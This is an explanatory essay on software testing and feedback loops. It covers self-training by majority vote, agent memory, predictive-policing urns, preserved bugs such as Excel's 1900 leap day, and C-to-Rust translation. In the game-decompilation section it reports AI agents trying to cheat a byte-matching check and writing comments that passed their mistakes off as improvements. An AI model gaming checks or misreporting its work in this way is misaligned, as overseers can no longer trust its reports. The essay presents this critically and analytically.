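False answers made by editing an existing sentence are easier to check than ones a language model writes freely, because each can be compared with its original. Ballı used a simple program to change the first number in each of 50 Turkish sentences, with a deliberate fault that left 20 unchanged, and this comparison found all 20. Freely written answers have no original, so Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 items from each source before calculating anything. Reading 13 items gives a 99% chance of seeing at least one faulty item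 if 30% are faulty, but if only 1% are faulty, reading 20 gives about an 18% chance.

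## How do repeated rounds of learning strengthen a defect?

The faulty tests and answer keys in the last section stayed the same throughout training. In some systems, the learner's output becomes part of what it learns from later, so a defect can grow with each round.

Repeated rounds of learning can strengthen a defect, preserve it or remove it. Suppose the shop replaces its checkout with a model trained on the log in which 20% of orders of exactly 50 are wrongly charged 5, and retrains it every month on the charges it has made itself. If the model samples its charges, the share of wrong ones stays at roughly 20%. If it always picks the most probable charge, the defect disappears in the first month. But if the share had started at 60%, always picking the most probable charge would mean that every order of 50 was charged 5 from then on, and the new logs would contain no correct charges for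 those orders.

A single round of copying passes a defect on. Repeated rounds strengthen it only if some step in each round makes the defect more common. Tests that enforce faults can accumulate in a project without such a step, because each test only preserves its own fault. Two simple models show loops that include one.

### Voting for the wrong answer

A language model can train without an answer key by voting. *TTRL* (2025) describes one version, in which the model answers a question many times and training rewards the answers that match the most common one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual justification. If each of *N* answers is independently right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

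Σ C(*N*, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed over every *k* above *N*/2

where C(*N*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers out of *N*. When *p* is above a half, this approaches 1 as *N* grows.

If a model is right 40% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, a vote among 11 of its answers is right only 24.7% of the time, and a vote among 101 only about 2%. Voting makes the result worse because the wrong answers all agree. If they were spread evenly over six alternatives, each would appear 10% of the time and the right answer would usually get the most votes.

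Training then acts on the result. Suppose each round doubles the odds of whichever answer wins the vote.

| Stage | Model is right | Next vote of 11 is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 40% | 25% |
| After one wrong vote | 25% | 3% |
| After two wrong votes | 14% | 0.2% |
| After one right vote | 57% | 69% |

The model can recover if the first vote happens to favour the correct answer, but is unlikely to otherwise. After many rounds, it has about a 19% chance of being almost always right and an 81% chance of being almost always wrong. Voting therefore lowers its average accuracy from 40% to 19%.

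Doubling the odds is a simplification, but multiplying them by a fixed factor is realistic. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) shows that under a standard training objective, fully optimizing for one round's vote does this to the odds of the winning answer. Real training goes only part of the way in each round. The paper also proves that if the same answer keeps winning, its probability approaches 1. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability, whether or not it is right.

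### Looking where the records are

A feedback loop can also mislead when every record in it is accurate. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studied software that uses past incidents to decide where to send police officers. The paper models this as an urn of balls in two colours, one for region A and one for region B. Each day someone draws a ball, puts it back, and sends an officer to the region that matches its colour. If the officer finds an incident, a new ball of that colour goes into the urn.

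Suppose a visit finds an incident 10% of the time in region A and 11% of the time in region B. Officers should then spend 11/21 of their visits, or 52.4%, in B. If the urn starts with equal numbers of balls for each region, 52.4% of the first new records come from B. But once B has 52.4% of the balls, it gets 52.4% of the visits and supplies 54.8% of the new records. At every stage, the odds that the next record comes from B are 1.1 times the odds of drawing a B ball from the urn, so B's share keeps rising. Ensign and colleagues prove that it approaches 100%.

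When the rates are equal, each colour's share of the urn settles at a random value, which need not be one half. The starting balls determine how likely each value is. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share is equally likely.

The proof is about the long run, which can take a very long time to arrive. If the rates are 10% and 11% and both regions start with the same number of records, region A's records would have to grow by a factor of about 3.5 billion before B got 90% of the visits. The shift is faster when the rates differ more or old records are dropped sooner. In a simulation based on drug use in the two Oakland regions with the most recorded incidents, each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing every day. Within 1,000 days, the urn was sending every officer to the busier region, which should have received 56.7% of them.

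Ensign and colleagues' correction discards records in proportion to how often officers visit the region. After an officer finds an incident, someone draws a second ball, and the new ball goes in only if the two colours differ. If *a* is region A's share of the urn, and λ_A and λ_B are the rates at which visits find incidents, the chances of adding a ball are

- for A: *a* × λ_A × (1 − *a*)
- for B: (1 − *a*) × λ_B × *a*

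The shares cancel, so new records arrive in the ratio λ_A to λ_B. In the example, that ratio is 10 to 11 whatever the urn contains, and B's share settles at 52.4%. Weighting each record in inverse proportion to the chance of a visit, as the Horvitz–Thompson estimator does in survey statistics, would have the same effect.

The correction restores the true rates only if visits find incidents at the true rates. If officers noticed twice as large a share of incidents in B as in the other region, the corrected urn would settle on the resulting distorted ratio. The correction also requires both regions to keep receiving visits, because a region that nobody visits produces no records to reweight.

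Residents' reports of incidents don't depend on where officers go, so they limit the distortion. If these reports match the true rates and count as much as officers' own findings, B's final share is 53.6% under the paper's formula. A team that tests mainly the parts of a program where it has already found bugs creates a similar loop, and user complaints would serve the same purpose as the residents' reports.

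### Early evidence from pseudo-labels

A version of the voting problem appeared in image recognition before it appeared in language models. In *pseudo-labelling*, a network trains on a few labelled images, labels many others itself, and then trains on those too. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) showed in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* that, in the simple form of this method, the network overfits to its own wrong labels, an effect known as *confirmation bias*. They reduced it by training on blends of two images and their labels, and by including a minimum number of the originally labelled images in every batch. With these changes, pseudo-labelling outperformed the methods most researchers then preferred.

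*Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) found that the bias was worse with fewer true labels, and suggested that most of it arises early in training. Better labels at the start improved the final result. Similarly, the first vote in the voting model largely decides its final outcome.

### Rewards from majority votes

Majority-vote training often works well at first. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used it on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. On two of three training sets, the model did about as well on new problems as one trained with true answers. On the third, which had about 17,000 harder problems, its performance peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while the model trained with true answers kept improving.

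After the fall, the model wrote nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every question. Such answers always agree with each other, so they earn the full reward. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from a smaller model. When asked how to prepare a sugar solution, that model correctly calculated that it needed 68.4 g of sucrose but gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about the speed of a wheel, and both answers earned the full reward.

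When He and colleagues tested five rewards based on the agreement among a model's own answers or on its confidence, nearly every setting they tried eventually made the model worse. Even with the most stable settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 training steps.

Giving the same answer to every question is a different failure from settling on a wrong answer to one question. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on just 30 competition problems, its answers to each problem soon agreed. Every answer then earned the same reward, so training stopped changing the model, and accuracy stayed high. A small training set can therefore keep a model from giving one answer to everything while still leaving it with fixed wrong answers to individual problems.

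Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, looked for such errors by tracking accuracy on individual problems. Overall, accuracy fell during training on 21.6% of problems, while only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, Llama-3.2-3B became less accurate on 53.8%, but Qwen3-4B, which could already solve most of them, became less accurate on only 0.8%.

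On the problems that Llama got wrong by the end of training, the right answer won about 58% of votes at the start and almost none in the last third. Lin and colleagues selected these problems because the model's final answers were wrong, so some decline was inevitable. The high starting figure is more informative because it shows that the model often lost right answers it had been finding.

Llama's average score on the same 500 problems nevertheless rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. If accuracy had fallen to zero on all of the 53.8% of problems that lost accuracy, the score could not have exceeded 46.2%. Either the model still solved many of them some of the time, or the score comes from an earlier point in training. The average hides losses, but "lost accuracy" must cover mild declines as well as severe ones.

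### Why wrong votes can still help

The voting model treats each question separately, but real training combines many questions into one change to the model. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) found that at ordinary batch sizes, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to that question. A wrong vote therefore does little harm unless other wrong votes push the model in the same direction.

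Researchers corrupted correct grades in two ways and compared the resulting change to the model with the change that correct grades would produce. They measured how closely the directions of the two changes matched, with 1 meaning the same direction and 0 meaning unrelated directions. Reversing 20% of the grades at random left the measure at about 1. Reversing the same share by a rule that targeted the longest right answers and the shortest wrong ones reduced it to 0.29. When the rule reversed about 31% of the grades, the measure fell to −0.13, which means training pushed the model slightly away from the right direction.

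Errors in real majority votes behaved like the random errors. In one model's first batch, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer, but the combined update was still expected to improve accuracy on 82% of them. Of 66 hard problems that started with a wrong majority answer and were not in the training batches, 13 had a right one after 20 steps. He et al. saw a similar effect on a smaller scale. They trained a model separately on six problems, rewarding confident answers that were mostly wrong, and its answers to two unrelated problems still went from wrong to right.

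Training on true answers still improved accuracy more than training on majority votes. On the 500 mathematics problems, the accuracy of Wilson and colleagues' majority votes rose from 74.7% to 77.2% when they trained on votes and to 84.5% when they trained on true answers. The reported results stop at step 20, well before the collapses in the other studies, but errors from successive steps were already adding up slightly faster than they would by chance.

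For software, it matters whether a model's mistakes share a pattern. Code models repeat mistakes that many programmers make, such as typing `>` for `>=`, and these could push training in the same direction across many tasks. Wilson and colleagues expect voting to fail on widely shared misconceptions, but their experiments covered mathematics, where they found no such pattern. The models in these training experiments had 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the results may not hold for today's leading models.

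### Agents that learn from their own records

An agent can pass on its errors to later tasks without any change to the underlying model. Many agents store records of past tasks and retrieve similar ones as examples for new tasks. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested three such agents. One answered questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on a network.

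One study compared four ways of managing an agent's memory. The agent kept a fixed set of initial examples, stored every result, stored results that a language model approved, or stored only results that matched the right answer. The last option stood in for a careful human reviewer.

| What the agent stores | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
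| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| What a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| What matches the right answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything gave the lowest success rate for all three agents, although the difference was negligible for network attacks. When a new task closely resembled a stored one, the agent's output usually resembled the stored output, including its mistakes.

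These averages don't show whether the errors grew, so Xiong and colleagues reran the driving agent with the same retrieved examples but replaced its stored outputs with correct ones. The gap between the two versions widened over time when the agent stored every output or only those a language model approved. It narrowed with the strict filter, and after about 2,000 tasks the agent did better with its own outputs than with the correct ones.

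Agents may also store general rules they infer from their records. Suppose an agent reads the shop's old log, writes down "orders of 50 pay 5", and quotes that charge to customers. The quotes go into its memory. If someone then deletes the rule, the agent can infer it again from the quotes. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls this *error reproduction*.

One design keeps the records but writes new guidance for each task and discards it afterwards. Across three simulated environments and three models, agents using this design succeeded on 59.9% of tasks, compared with 53.5% for agents that kept only records and 49.0% for agents that kept only rules. In a more direct comparison, agents wrote guidance in the same way and either stored or discarded it. Discarding it helped in all four settings, by 3.3 to 28 percentage points.

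This shows that storing rules hurt these agents, but not that reproduced errors were the reason. In most settings, rules inferred from records made under a suspect rule were more often suspect too. However, a rule counted as suspect if the agent did worse on tasks where it retrieved that rule, which could also happen if those tasks were harder. The discarding design doesn't fully stop errors from carrying over between rounds, because bad guidance can still affect the records that the agent keeps.

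### What stops the growth

Right answers from outside the loop can reverse this process, but more are needed the longer they are delayed. In the voting model, the right answer would have to replace the vote in about 34% of rounds at the start, or 48% after one wrong vote, just to make a move towards the truth as likely as a move away from it.

A much smaller number of true answers can show when to stop training. Shafayat and colleagues found that holding back 1% of the training problems, with their answers, was enough to identify the point where performance peaked. Stopping there keeps the gains but doesn't correct errors the model has already learned. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how an outside tool can do more, by overturning a popular wrong answer before training rewards it. He and colleagues favour checks such as running a program or verifying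 a formal proof, because these don't change as the model does.

Taking all the votes from the original model before training begins also breaks the loop. Some labels will still be wrong, but their number can't grow as training continues. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiments, this made training much more stable and worked about as well as fresh votes. Wilson and colleagues, however, found that although the original model's labels were nearly as accurate as fresh ones, training on them achieved much less of the improvement that true answers would have produced.

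*Co-rewarding* (2025) compares answers to a question with answers to a rephrased version of it. In its experiments, voting accuracy stayed stable with this method but declined sharply with ordinary majority voting. The comparison should help with errors that depend on wording, though a misconception that persists after rephrasing would still produce the majority answer to both versions.

Deleting bad records works if something can identify them reliably. Xiong and colleagues removed records that had repeatedly led to poor results. Accuracy on network attacks rose from 63.3% to 67.7% when they judged those results against the right answers, but fell from 60.7% to 53.1% when a language model judged them. Deleting a faulty rule is not enough if records made under it remain, as in the shop example. Wang and colleagues logged which rules were in the agent's context when it made each record, and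 a similar log would help find the affected records.

The simplest remedy for the urn model is to choose some visits at random, regardless of the records. If one visit in ten goes to a region picked by coin toss, and only those visits count towards the estimates, the other nine cannot distort them. This is slow, because telling rates of 10% and 11% apart with reasonable confidence takes about 7,500 random visits to each region, or 150,000 visits in all.

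Random exploration is less useful with voting, because nothing marks the right answer as right when the model produces it. Lin and colleagues reduced the damage by giving small rewards to common minority answers, weakening rewards while the winning answer kept changing, and sometimes skipping problems where a disputed answer had become dominant. With Llama, this cut the share of problems that lost accuracy from 60.2% to 28.0%. The method keeps more right answers available for longer, but it also preserves wrong ones because it can't distinguish between them.

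## When is reproducing a known bug the right choice?

People sometimes keep a bug on purpose because correcting it would do more damage than leaving it alone. Suppose a shop's checkout wrongly charges shipping on orders of exactly 50. The shop's accounting program rejects a day's sales if any order of 50 or less has no shipping charge, because whoever wrote that check saw a charge on every such order in old sales records. When a programmer fixes the checkout, the first order of exactly 50 ships free, and the accounting program rejects all of that day's sales.

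Engineers call the general pattern *Hyrum's law*, after the software engineer Hyrum Wright. The law, as Feathers quotes it in *Breaking and Mending Compatibility*, is that once a system has enough users, "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody", whatever its documentation promises. Feathers points out that users complain quickly when a change breaks something, which helps a project stay compatible. Their complaints can also force the project to keep behaviour its developers don't want.

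The law is an exaggeration, but a developer usually can't tell in advance which details matter to someone. The harm of breaking whatever depends on a bug therefore has to be weighed against the harm the bug does. In the shop, customers lose money on every order of 50, and one programmer can repair the accounting program in an afternoon, so the shop should fix both. The answer can be different when millions of files and programs that belong to strangers depend on the bug.

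### The extra day in Excel

Excel stores a date as a count of days, with 1 January 1900 as day 1. It treats day 60 as 29 February 1900, a date that never existed because 1900 was not a leap year. As a result, the number for every date from 1 March 1900 onward is one too high.

Excel's treatment of 1900 as a leap year came from Lotus 1-2-3, an earlier spreadsheet. According to Microsoft's *Excel incorrectly assumes that the year 1900 is a leap year*, the assumption made leap years easier for Lotus to handle and harmed almost no calculations. Microsoft copied it so that Excel could use the same day numbers, and has since decided that correcting it is possible but would cause more problems than it solved. If Excel dropped 29 February 1900, a workbook that stores 61 for 1 March 1900 would show 2 March, and every later date in every existing workbook would also move forward a day. Leaving the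 error in place mainly affects dates in the first two months of 1900, which few people use.

Excel users who work with dates from early 1900 can get odd results. In *Excel date calculation bug*, a user subtracted 1 February 1900 from 1 March 1900 in a worksheet and got 29 days, while Excel's built-in programming language gave the correct answer, 28. A contributor to LibreOffice, a free office suite, asked for a note in its documentation because dates before 1 March 1900 differ between its spreadsheet and Excel.

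Avoiding the bug also created two incompatible date systems. Microsoft's *Differences between the 1900 and the 1904 date system in Excel* explains that early Macintosh versions started their calendar in 1904 to avoid the problem. The date 5 July 1998 is 34,519 in the 1904 system and 35,981 in the other, so copying the bare number between them shifts the date by 1,462 days. Excel for Macintosh now uses the 1900 system by default, including its false day.

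### A browser engine that had to match byte for byte

Translating a whole program into another language raises this question for all of its bugs at once, including those nobody has found. Ladybird is a web browser built from scratch, mostly in C++. In February 2026 its founder, Andreas Kling, translated part of its JavaScript engine into Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors. *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Kling, 2026) describes how he steered two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, with hundreds of small prompts and then asked different models to look for mistakes. The work produced about 25,000 lines of Rust in about two weeks, and Kling estimates that it would have taken months by hand.

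This part of the engine reads the JavaScript on a web page, builds a tree representing its structure, and turns the tree into *bytecode*, simple instructions that the rest of the engine carries out. From the start, Kling required the Rust version's output to match the C++ version's byte for byte. The two versions matched on 52,898 tests from test262, the standard test suite for JavaScript, and on 12,461 of Ladybird's own tests. Kling also browsed the web in a mode that ran both versions on every script and compared the results.

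A comparison like this doesn't require knowing the right answer, so any web page can serve as a test, but it can't reveal a bug that both versions share. The test262 suite could, because its expected results come from the language standard. Kling reports no regressions on it, but a test that both versions fail doesn't count as a regression, and the engine did fail some. In its March newsletter, Ladybird (2026) credits a contributor with fixing one cause of these failures, a mistake in how the project read the tests' settings.

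Requiring identical bytes also forbids harmless differences. The Rust code copies how the C++ code chose where to store intermediate values, because a different choice would have changed the bytecode even if every script still ran correctly. Kling put compatibility first and called correctness "a close second."

The developers took a different approach in March when they replaced the engine's code for matching text patterns. The new design ran about six times faster on one benchmark. Its bytecode was not supposed to match the old version's, so they checked it with test suites from V8 and WebKit, the projects behind the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Safari. Those tests can expose old Ladybird bugs, but only in the cases they cover.

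### Rebuilding a game, glitches included

*Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) lists several reasons why hobbyists rebuild the source code of old video games from the finished programs. Archivists want to recover code that may be lost, while others want to modify a game or run it on new machines. Speedrunners, who try to finish games as fast as possible, search the code for glitches they can use. If the rebuilt code left out those glitches, it would be useless for that search.

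Many of these projects aim for *matching decompilation*, writing source code that compiles to the same bytes as the original game. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* argues that this suits AI agents unusually well, because they can test their own work for hours without a person grading it.

*500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes a project that began without such a test. The project used AI agents to rebuild a shooter, which Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies as the 2009 game *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2*. The team wanted an accurate copy, but also bug fixes, security fixes and versions for other operating systems. After a month the agents had rebuilt about 80% of the game, and it could start and load maps. The code was very readable but often wrong. The agents had invented some logic, removed other logic as unnecessary,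 and replaced simple variables with far slower lookups.

Another agent had reviewed all this work. Heumann says departures from the original could pass as improvements because the team had never properly defined "correctness". The agents that wrote the code also left comments justifying the changes, and the reviewer accepted those comments without checking them against the game.

The team then postponed the improvements and added an automatic comparison with the original. According to Tom's Hardware, the agents first tried to cheat it. By October the rebuilt source contained 99% of the game's functions, and 83% matched byte for byte. The rest may still be correct, since two pieces of code can behave identically but compile to different bytes.

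A matching copy of an old game also contains any security holes in the original, which is a good reason to fix them before playing online.

### Keeping the outputs but not the memory errors

Translators from C to Rust can't aim for a perfect copy, because the translation is meant to remove some of the C program's behaviour. A C program can read or write past the end of a list, which may corrupt other data or let an attacker take control. Safe Rust code stops with an error instead, which programmers call a *panic*. DARPA's *Translating All C to Rust* describes a US defence research programme that aims to automate the translation and so eliminate this class of vulnerability. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (2025), a researcher on one of the programme's projects says the translation must preserve the program's core functionality.

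*AdaTrans* (2026) sets two conditions for translating C to Rust. The Rust program must give the same outputs as the C program on a set of tests, and the Rust compiler must accept it. These conditions can conflict if a test triggers a memory error in the C program, because the recorded output is then accidental. The first condition also depends on the quality of the tests, and *Translating Large-Scale C Repositories to Idiomatic Rust* (2025) finds that many test suites in this field run little of the code or contain tests that check nothing.

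A more exact answer comes from Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026), in *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*. They require *refinement*, which means that everything the Rust program can do is something the C program could have done:

Beh(Rust) ⊆ Beh(C)

Here Beh is the set of a program's possible behaviours, each a record of its exchanges with the outside world and its final result. The C standard places no requirements on a program that makes certain errors, such as reading past the end of an array. This is *undefined behaviour*, and the formal definition allows a program that reaches it to do anything. Beh(C) then contains every possible continuation, so the Rust program may stop with a panic.

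Suppose the shop's checkout is in C and also looks up a surcharge in a list of ten delivery zones.

| Case | C program | Rust program | Equal outputs? | Refinement? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Order of exactly 50 | charges 5 | charges 5 | yes | yes |
| Order of exactly 50 | charges 5 | charges 0 | no | no |
| Eleventh zone, past the end of the list | adds whatever number is in memory | panics | no | yes |

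Refinement lets the translator drop the memory error, because C doesn't define that behaviour. The translator must still reproduce the overcharge, because C defines what `total > 50` means, even though the shop intended something else.

Kim and colleagues had AI agents write the proofs and a proof checker verify them. Of 519 translations, they proved 486 correct, at an average cost of about $3 for each translation they could handle. An older tool, VERT, had wrongly reported errors in 120 of the 486. In 32 of those cases, it did so because it required equal outputs. For example, it rejected a Rust program that panicked where the C program's behaviour was undefined.

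The new tool also reported errors in 26 translations, but only three were real. One of the three involves text of more than four billion characters. The C program stores the length in a variable too small to hold it, so a length of 2³² + 3 becomes 3, and the program handles only the first three characters. The Rust version panics. The C programmer probably didn't intend to ignore the other four billion characters, but by this standard a correct translation has to ignore them too. The other two translations panic when the computer runs out of memory, whereas the C program would receive a signal that it could handle. Kim and colleagues concede that some people would accept these two translations.

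In 20 of the 23 false reports, a calculation in the C program went outside the range its numbers can hold, which is undefined behaviour. The tool compares the programs after compilation, and by then the compiler had turned the overflow into an ordinary wrong number. The tool therefore treated that number as correct and required the Rust program to match it, although C does not guarantee it.

Refinement can still break things for users. By Hyrum's law, somebody may rely on what a C program happens to do after a memory error, even though the C standard doesn't guarantee that behaviour. A translation that panics instead will stop their work.

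### Preserving a bug without endorsing it

A preserved bug misleads people only if they take it for intended behaviour. Here are two tests that the shop might keep for its unfixed checkout:

```
def test_free_shipping_starts_above_50():
    assert shipping(50) == 5

def test_known_bug_50_should_ship_free():
    assert shipping(50) == 5
```

Both tests make the same check. They protect the accounting program equally well until someone fixes the code, and then both fail. The first records a false rule, so it could lead a programmer to undo the fix, as the shop's recorded test could, while the second makes it clear that the expected value should now be 0.

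The label protects people's understanding and nothing else. Customers still pay 5 too much, whatever the test's name.

Developers can't label bugs they haven't found, but they can at least state what their comparison established. Kling did this by describing the Rust output as identical to the C++ output and ranking compatibility above correctness. Anyone who later finds a mistake in the bytecode has no reason to think that somebody chose it. A characterization test with a neutral name likewise gives readers no reason to think that somebody chose the single value it checks.

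Labels that identify a bug can also get separated from the data it produces. Microsoft uses the word "incorrectly" in the title of its page about Excel treating 1900 as a leap year, but a column of dates exported from Excel doesn't include that warning. A model trained on enough of those columns could learn that February 1900 had 29 days.

A label can also be false. The comments that misled Heumann's reviewer in effect labelled mistakes as deliberate improvements, and the agents that wrote the comments had made the mistakes themselves. A label is more trustworthy if it points to something a reader can check, such as the shop's written rule, which is one reason to record where each expected value came from.

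### Correcting in a separate step

A team that wants to translate a program and fix a bug in it can translate first and fix the bug afterwards. Suppose the shop translates its checkout and compares the two versions on 1,000 logged orders, 20 of them for exactly 50. If the programmer keeps the bug during the translation, the comparison should find no differences, and any that appear are translation mistakes. Fixing the bug afterwards should change exactly 20 charges, each from 5 to 0. If the programmer does both at once, somebody has to work out which differences are corrections and which are mistakes. A translation mistake that removed the charge on orders of 50 would look like the fix.

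Ladybird followed this order. In February, the Rust version was on by default, but developers could switch back to C++ or run both and compare them (Ladybird, 2026). In March, the project deleted the old version, about 20,000 lines of C++, and began removing code that existed only to keep the two compatible.

While both versions existed, the project had to maintain two programs that did the same job. A bug fix in one would have shown up as a difference unless someone made the same fix in the other. The translated code was also clumsier than it needed to be, and Kling had to put off simplifying it until the C++ version could be deleted. Deleting it ended the double work, but developers can no longer easily compare the two versions, so they have to rely on tests to check later changes to the Rust code.

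Memory errors have to be corrected during translation, because safe Rust can't reproduce them. Refinement makes this manageable by defining in advance which differences from the original are allowed, so a reviewer doesn't have to judge each one.

For other bugs, delaying the second step risks never taking it. In the meantime, the shop's customers keep overpaying, and new programs may come to depend on the old charge. Microsoft could easily have dropped the false day before anyone had saved an Excel workbook, though Excel would then have disagreed with Lotus. Every workbook saved since then has made the correction harder.

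## Where can expected behaviour come from, if not from the implementation?

Labelling or fixing a bug requires an expected value that did not come from the code. The source of that value can be wrong sometimes, as long as its mistakes have different causes from the program's. Suppose a program is wrong on 2% of inputs and a written rule is wrong on 5%. If these mistakes are unrelated, both are wrong on 0.1% of inputs, so comparing them exposes at least 95% of the program's errors. If someone wrote the rule by reading the program, the two agree on every input, so comparing them exposes none of the errors.

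### Written requirements

A requirement describes what a business or its users want from a program. A tester gets an expected value from one by picking a case and working out the result from the text before running the code. The shop's rule, "orders of 50 or more ship free", gives a shipping charge of 0 for an order of 50, so a test based on it fails on the faulty checkout. Requirements can also expose cases that the programmer forgot. Their usual weakness is that they leave things out. The shop's rule doesn't mention discounts, so two testers could reasonably disagree about whether an order of 55 with 10 off ships free.

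In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma and Eistv (2026) ran a small pilot to see whether language models can derive expected results this way. They used ten real bugs from one Java library of text and number utilities in the Defects4J collection. For each bug, they compared the faulty and fixed versions, described the change as a requirement in ordinary business language, and wrote a reference oracle by hand. Five models then received the requirement and the method's name and signature, but not its code, and had to write a program to compute the right result. The table shows how often the models' results matched the reference oracle and how often they matched the library.

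| Model | Agreed with the requirement | Agreed with the library |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 88.9% | 85.9% |
| Llama-3 70B | 87.0% | 84.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.8% | 80.8% |
| Gemma-3n | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Mistral-7B (nine bugs) | 66.2% | 64.4% |

Four of the five models were closer to the requirement than to the library. The gaps were small, but they could not have been much larger because the reference oracle and the library agreed on 95.8% of cases, which limits the gap to about four points. Accuracy also varied greatly from bug to bug. All five models were perfect on a bug about time zones, and none did well on one that involved choosing a number type by counting digits.

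Ten bugs from one library can't establish much, as Ma and Eistv acknowledge. The researchers also wrote the requirements from the fixes, so the requirements were not independent of the code. If a fix was wrong, the requirement and the reference oracle would be wrong in the same way. The models may also have memorized the library. The prompts named its classes, and Ramos and colleagues found that models had learned the fixed files in Defects4J well.

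A larger experiment gives less encouraging results. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* used about 6,000 hard-to-find faults in code written by language models. Generated test suites triggered 32% to 39% of the faults but detected only 1% to 2%, mostly because the tests' expected values were wrong. When the models worked out those values from the task description without seeing the code, detection improved by only about 6.6% on average.

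### Public documentation

A library's documentation describes how each function should behave, so a tester can turn those descriptions into checks. If the code and the documentation disagree, at least one of them needs correcting.

Panayotov (2026), in *The JDK contradicts its own documentation*, applied this idea to ten areas of Java's standard library. The project restated the documentation as formal specifications in Allium, a language made by Panayotov's employer, JUXT, so the article also advertises a product. Allium's tools derived 645 obligations from the specifications. One is that reversing a list twice restores its order. A language model then wrote about 100 programs to check the obligations. Whenever a check failed, the model tried to show that the specification misstated the documentation.

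That last step eliminated about 100 apparent contradictions, more than 40 of them because the test was wrong. For instance, sixty text encodings seemed to damage text when a program encoded and then decoded it, but their documentation allows several characters to share the same bytes. Fifteen contradictions remained. The programs ran 17.6 billion checks, but about 17 billion of them tested a single rule about random numbers.

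One of the fifteen involves copies of linked lists. A program can create a reversed view of the list 1, 2, 3, copy that view, and add 4 to the copy. According to the documentation, the copy should be separate, so the original list should not change. In every version since Java 21, the original becomes 1, 2, 3, 4. Nineteen similar classes passed the same checks. A test recorded from the linked list's behaviour would have accepted the extra 4 as correct.

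As of August 2026, Panayotov had reported this defect and was waiting for Java's maintainers to assess it, with reports on the others to follow. The maintainers' view matters because documentation can be ambiguous or wrong. One entry in the public bug tracker of OpenJDK, the project that develops Java, concerns the description of `reversed()`. Adding an item to the front of a reversed view adds it to the back of the original, but a reader could take the description to mean the front. The maintainers clarified the text. Another entry shows that the clarified text contained a sentence that looked like a testable requirement but was not meant as one, so anyone who treated every sentence as a requirement would have tested it.

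OpenJDK has also reached different decisions on reports of inconsistencies. It resolved one as fixed after a user found that stress tests contradicted what another collection's documentation appeared to mean. Another user reported that a list reversed twice handled removals differently from one reversed once, and OpenJDK closed that report as "Not an Issue". Panayotov's fifteen findings are therefore well-supported candidates, and some may turn out to be faults in the documentation.

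### Standards

A standard gives expected values for many programs at once, as the JavaScript standard did for Ladybird's engine. It can also expose an error that a program shares with its own documentation, such as the one in Java's square-root function for decimal numbers.

Java stores each of these numbers with a *scale*, the count of digits after the decimal point. The number 10 has a scale of 0, and 10.0 has a scale of 1. A square root should have about half the scale of the original number, so half of an odd scale has to be rounded. IEEE 754, the standard for computer arithmetic, uses *exponents*, which are scales with the opposite sign. It rounds half the exponent down, which is the same as rounding half the scale up. The square root of 100.0 should therefore be 10.0, but Java rounded the scale down and returned 10.

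OpenJDK's *Correct scale handling of BigDecimal.sqrt* attributes the error to an oversight when the function was first added. According to the tracker entry, the specification and the implementation both used the wrong rounding, so comparing them would not have revealed the error. In *RFR*, a discussion of a related change, Darcy (2025) admits including the bug. Darcy had noted the correct rule in the tracker but not carried it over to the documentation or the code.

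Java 26 corrected both, but the correction seems to have introduced a different bug. One of Panayotov's fifteen contradictions comes from a correction to the square-root scale that fixed the general case but broke the case of zero, and this is almost certainly the same change. The maintainers had already fixed the bug in test builds of the next version. Once the documentation was right, comparing the code with it could reveal a remaining error in the code.

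The standard was correct. The mistake came from translating its rule about exponents into a rule about scales, and anyone who derives expected values from a standard can make a similar mistake. Standards also leave some behaviour undefined. The C standard, for example, doesn't define what happens when a program reads past the end of an array.

### Formal specifications

A formal specification is precise enough for a tool to prove that a program follows it on every input, including those that no tester would think to try. However, the proof doesn't show that the specification itself is correct.

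Suppose someone writes a specification for the shop by reading the faulty checkout: "the charge is 0 if the total is above 50, and 5 otherwise." A proof tool will confirm that the code follows this for every possible order. If *P* is the code and *Ŝ* is the specification, the proof establishes that

*P*(*x*) = *Ŝ*(*x*) for every order *x*

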